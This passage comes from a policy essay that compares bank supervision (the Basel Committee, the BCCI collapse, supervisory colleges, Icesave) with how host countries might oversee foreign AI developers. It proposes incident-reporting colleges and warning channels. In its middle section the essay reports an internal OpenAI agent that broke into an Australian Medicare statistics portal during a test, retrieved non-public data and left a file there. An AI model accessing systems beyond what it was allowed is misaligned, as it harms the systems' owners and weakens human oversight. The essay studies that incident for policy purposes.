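Countries comply partly because those with the largest markets expect it. In 1987 the United States and Britain announced that they would apply common capital rules. Other countries, including Japan, had reason to fear that their banks would face barriers in New York and London, and the whole Committee adopted a capital standard the next year. Since 2012, experts from other member countries have also compared each member's rules with the standards and published a grade. In 2014 they gave the European Union the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant".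 The grade was embarrassing, but the Committee could not make the EU change its rules.

Mehta proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Countries would agree on a common form for reporting dangers and recognise one another's work. Bodies such as the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute would collect the reports. The Basel Committee, however, brings together supervisors who already have legal powers at home. Mehta acknowledges that neither of the two American bodies proposed for this role can require developers to report incidents.

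### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972 by the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi, showed how a bank could use borders to avoid scrutiny. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked mostly in London. It eventually did business in about 70 countries. Until 1987 the two main banks had different auditors, so neither auditor saw the whole group. BCCI hid its losses by moving money between its companies and inventing loans.

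Luxembourg was formally a home supervisor of BCCI, but the bank did nearly all of its business elsewhere. The Bank of England supervised the British branches and did not want responsibility for the rest. In the late 1980s several supervisors formed a college, a group that meets to share information about one bank. This was better than working separately, but no member had the duty or the power to examine the whole bank.

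In early 1991 the Bank of England ordered an investigation by the auditors Price Waterhouse, who reported fraud on a huge scale. Supervisors in several countries closed the bank together on 5 July. The following year, the Basel Committee issued four minimum standards:

1. A capable home supervisor should oversee every international bank on a consolidated basis.
2. A bank should need consent from both its home and host supervisors before it opens abroad.
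3. The home supervisor should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth standard makes the others enforceable. A small country that wants to attract banks may have little interest in supervising them well, but the banks will want good supervision if London and New York would otherwise refuse to let them in.

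### Supervisory colleges

Supervisory colleges became standard for large international banks after 2008. The home supervisor chairs the college and usually invites a small core of host supervisors from the countries where the bank does most of its business. A larger group of host supervisors meets less often and receives less information. Members share their assessments of the bank's risks, their examination plans and their important findings, and promise in writing to keep them confidential. A separate group usually plans for a crisis.

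Supervisors use a college mainly to talk, and each keeps its own legal powers. The EU goes further by requiring home and host supervisors to try to agree on how much extra capital a bank must hold under Pillar 2. If they cannot agree within four months, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiary it supervises.

#### Iceland's foreign depositors

A supervisory college cannot give a small country the means to supervise and insure very large banks, as the collapse of Iceland's banks in October 2008 showed. Landsbanki had attracted hundreds of thousands of savers in Britain and the Netherlands to its online Icesave accounts. It took the deposits through branches, so under European rules Iceland had the main responsibility for supervising the bank and insuring its deposits. By the time of the collapse, the assets of Iceland's three largest banks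 were roughly ten times the size of its economy.

When Landsbanki failed, Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new bank that stayed open and left foreign deposits in the old one. The British government used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets in Britain. Britain and the Netherlands repaid their savers and asked Iceland for about €4 billion, or more than €12,000 per Icelander. Icelandic voters twice rejected repayment deals, and in 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken the deposit insurance rules. The old bank's assets eventually covered the debt, though nobody could have relied on this in 2008.

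Another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, had taken British deposits through a British subsidiary. It failed too, but British authorities could move its online savings accounts to another bank within a day because the subsidiary was under their control.

More information would probably not have saved Icesave, because British supervisors had already worried about it for months and had pressed Landsbanki to move the accounts into a subsidiary. When the crisis came, Iceland's government put its own people first, as most governments would. Host countries have since become keener on subsidiaries for banks with many local savers. This protects the host country but somewhat weakens the group, which cannot easily use money held in one country to rescue a subsidiary in another.

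### What a host can reach at an AI developer

Most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, and people use their models nearly everywhere. A developer can serve a country over the internet without opening an office there. Even if it has a local subsidiary, that company may only sell subscriptions, and its files will contain little information about how the model behaved in training. A host country that seized the subsidiary would get only office equipment and perhaps a few months' revenue.

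A host country can still threaten to fine the developer or shut it out of the market, but the strength of the threat depends on the size of that market. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide. A country that provides 2% of this, or $800 million, cannot credibly demand a change that would cost the developer $2 billion a year, but one that provides 20%, or $8 billion, probably can.

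The interests of home and host countries can also diverge, as they did in Iceland. When the US government restricted Anthropic's best models in June, its order applied only to foreign nationals. A British hospital that depended on one of those models could not have appealed to its own country's supervisor, however good that supervisor's relations with Washington were.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how little a host may know. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. It tried and failed to get private data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to parliament, describes the agent as an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of public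 ones. The agent retrieved some non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach three months later. The delay had three parts:

| Who knew | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, apparently | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
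| OpenAI and the agency that runs the portal | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old tests that followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed the agency's address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, took four more days to confirm the weakness, and rated its impact as "low". Finding the incident sooner would have needed better monitoring by either side. A legal deadline could have removed most of the delay between OpenAI recording the incident and reporting it. The delay after the email arrived was Australia's own fault.

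OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and had learned that it is better to inform people early. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. No host could repeat that search without the records, so each had to trust that the company had searched properly.

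Australia could compel very little. OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report by ČT24. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declined to attend the hearing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

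Public anger achieved more than the law did. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI promised to notify those affected immediately, and told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. That is an improvement, but a smaller country with less press attention might not have got it.

### What hosts have now

The EU has the strongest powers of any host. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, wherever the developer is based. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for the developer with $40 billion in revenue. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a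 representative there to deal with the Commission.

These powers are weakest over models that a company uses only internally. Mehta points out that internal tools not meant for the market are largely outside any formal regime, including the EU's. If an internal agent like the one in Australia broke into a European website, the AI Act would therefore not clearly cover it.

Britain relies on voluntary agreements that let its AI Security Institute test several leading developers' models, often before release. The institute may understand the models better than most agencies with legal powers do, but it cannot require access or stop a release.

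In November the Australian government said it would make safety duties mandatory for frontier AI companies that want to operate in its market. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists rapid incident reporting and independent evaluation among these duties. A new regulator would enforce them, but the government has yet to say which companies they would cover and does not expect to bring a bill to parliament until 2027.

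A condition on market access would not bind a developer that stayed out of the Australian market, even though its agents could still reach Australian systems. The agent in the Medicare case reached the portal over the internet, which it could have done even if OpenAI had no Australian customers. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That law could in principle apply to a developer outside the market, though Australia would still need help from the developer's home country to collect evidence or arrest anyone.

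### A college for one developer

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, is American and has customers in 100 countries. A college for it might look like this:

| Member | What it would receive | What it would not receive |
|---|---|---|
| US supervisor, as chair | Everything its examiners can see | Nothing withheld by law |
| Core hosts, such as the EU, Britain and Japan | Ratings, serious findings, test results, planned release dates and all incident reports | Model weights, training algorithms and classified evidence |
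| Other hosts | A yearly summary and warnings about incidents that could affect them | Most findings on individual weaknesses |
| Any host that an incident has harmed | The full record of what the model did there, and help with repairs | Unrelated secrets |

The US supervisor would decide whether Alder could finish a training run or release a model, and each host would decide whether to allow the model in its own market. Core hosts could also send a few experts to join US examinations. They would then have more reason to trust the results, and Alder would not have to answer the same questions in ten countries.

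In a crisis, Alder and the supervisors should send warnings without waiting for a meeting. Alder would have 24 hours from first suspecting an intrusion to tell the US supervisor and the affected country, even if its information was incomplete. The US supervisor would then have another 24 hours to warn the core hosts, with enough detail for them to search their own systems. Each country would name an office staffed at all times, so that nobody had to rely on a public inbox.

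Under this rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Other hosts could have checked their health portals that week. An Australian official wanted OpenAI to say nothing publicly without mutual agreement. A host may have good reason to delay publicity while it repairs a weakness, but that should not delay a confidential warning to other hosts.

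The United States, however, has no such supervisor. The hosts could still meet, compare what each had learned, and probably get better answers from Alder together than separately. But none of them could examine the whole company, which was also the weakness of BCCI's college.

Host countries also could not easily apply the standard that solved this problem for banks. If they refused entry to every developer without an adequate home supervisor, they would lose all the leading American models. A few large markets might instead agree on common demands and wait for others to join, as the United States and Britain did with bank capital in 1987, though those two countries had the advantage of being home to many of the banks.

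#### State secrets

Military secrecy would limit what an AI developer's home supervisor could share with other countries. A bank's home supervisor may be slow to share bad news, but it rarely has military reasons for secrecy. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to the home country's spies, who might not want other governments to learn about those flaws. Officials would also classify some test results on biological or nuclear weapons. Close allies might see part of this evidence, but most countries would have to accept the home supervisor's word that a model was safe enough. They have less reason to do so after the order of June 2026.

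### The United States and China

No supervisory college is likely to include both the American and Chinese governments, since each would have to let the other look inside its best companies. The two have tried narrower forms of cooperation. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but little followed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that another round of talks was due in November.

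*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying in November that the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected them to exchange advice on testing models before release, and spoke of the warning channel as still being set up. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected.

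The US and China could run a warning channel despite their rivalry, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. They would have to agree on which incidents deserve a warning, and experts already differ. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A lower threshold would let the governments practise on minor incidents, making them more likely to believe each other about a major one. But it would also produce more warnings, and each could reveal something about a company's unreleased models.

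Triolo adds that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. State laws require American developers to report some incidents, but no federal law requires them to report to the US government. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might have nothing to send through the channel until the company chose to report it.
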